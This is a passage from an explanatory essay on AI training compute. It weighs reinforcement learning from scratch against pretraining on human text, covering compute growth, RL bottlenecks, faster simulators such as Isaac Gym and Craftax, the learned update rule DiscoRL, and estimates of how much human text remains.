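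Growth may slow long before that. About a third of the increase since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers use more chips at once. The leading developers can also increase their compute faster than chip production grows for a while, by taking a larger share of the world's supply. At the end of 2025 they probably had less than half of it between them, according to Epoch AI. Once they have most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply.

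The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of its maximum speed, it would take about five trillion years to reach 10^41 FLOP. If learning everything from scratch took that much compute, no realistic budget would be enough. But the anchor is so uncertain that a route needing far less compute remains possible.

### What a FLOP count leaves out

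A budget in FLOP treats all operations as interchangeable, but RL often can't make full use of its chips. Pretraining processes a fixed dataset, whereas an RL system has to act, observe, score and update in tight loops, as NVIDIA explains in its announcement of an engineering partnership with Ineffable. These loops strain memory, the connections between chips and the systems that run the model. Engineers from both companies are working on the problem, starting with NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips and moving on to Vera Rubin.

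A slow simulator limits how much faster chips can speed up training. In 2018, an early version of OpenAI Five used 128,000 ordinary processor cores to play Dota 2 and 256 graphics processors to train the network. If a simulator takes 90% of the training time and the network takes 10%, making the network twice as fast speeds up training by only about 5%.

Long episodes cause a delay that more chips can't remove. Extra chips allow more attempts per step, but a language model still has to write each attempt one token at a time, and each update should use responses from a recent version of the model. R1-Zero's run of 10,400 steps took 198 hours, or about 70 seconds per step. If each attempt needed a million tokens, as in Ord's estimate for o3, it would take 2.8 hours at 100 tokens a second, and the same number of steps in sequence would take 3.3 years.

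Developers can reduce the delay by updating the model while slower attempts are still running, but the model then learns from slightly outdated behaviour. They can also have the model learn more from each attempt, or use a model that writes faster. None of this speeds up the parts of an attempt that happen in the real world.

### Faster simulators and better algorithms

Some of these bottlenecks have become much smaller. In *SEED RL* (2019), Lasse Espeholt and colleagues at Google moved the policy's calculations from the many machines that ran the environments to a few central accelerators, which made experiments 40% to 80% cheaper in the cases they tested. According to Kahn, Espeholt is now in charge of compute and infrastructure at Ineffable.

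Moving the environment onto the accelerator can help even more. *Isaac Gym* (2021), from researchers at NVIDIA, simulates robots on the same graphics processor that trains the network, and reports training 100 to 1,000 times faster than when the simulation runs on a CPU. The humanoid that learned to walk in under an hour depended on this kind of simulation. *Craftax* (2024) includes a rewritten version of the survival game Crafter that runs up to 250 times faster than the original. Training for a billion steps in this version takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

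These gains apply where someone can write the world as a compact program, and they don't carry over easily to a world with people in it. A simulated person who can hold a conversation would probably have to be a language model, so each step of the simulation would take about as much compute as running the models that Ineffable wants to do without.

Better algorithms can reduce the number of attempts as well as their cost. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues had a computer search for one. Their method, DiscoRL, has two levels:

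1. Many agents practise in different environments. A second network, the meta-network, looks at each agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and tells it how to change its policy and predictions.
2. The system then adjusts the meta-network so that agents following its instructions earn more reward.

The meta-network replaces the update rule that a researcher would normally write by hand. The rule learned from 57 Atari games beat the hand-designed algorithms, including MuZero, on those games and took less running time than MuZero. It also worked well on games that weren't used in the search.

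This is one of the more promising results for Ineffable, where Oh now runs RL. But discovering the rule took a lot of practice in fast simulators, on games where an untrained agent can often score by accident. The result does not show that the rule would find a reward in a task where random behaviour almost never earns one.

A better algorithm also doesn't necessarily lower the crossover budget, because a system that starts from human data can use it too. If it halves the compute needed for all RL, both approaches benefit. It favors learning from scratch only if it speeds up the early phase, which starting from human data mostly skips.

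### How much human text is left?

The stock of human writing grows more slowly than compute. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public web holds about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected language models to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

A rough calculation gives similar dates. By a common rule, a model of the ordinary kind, which uses all its parameters for every token, makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Three hundred trillion tokens would then suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take

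```
6 × (15 × 10^12) × (300 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP
```

This is 54 times Grok 4's compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, training runs will reach that level in about two and a half years, at the beginning of 2028. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token tend to need more text. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, and at that ratio a run of only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP would use up the whole stock of text.

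Developers can extend the supply of text by repeating it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as having new text. With four passes, the stock would be enough for training runs of up to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. Private documents, video and text written by other models could add more, though model-written text is only as useful as the models that write it.

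Silver and Sutton are therefore right that the supply of human text will not keep up with compute for long. But each new model can start from the same text. The shortage limits how much more a developer can gain from pretraining and makes RL a better use of additional compute, but it is no reason to skip pretraining on the text that already exists.
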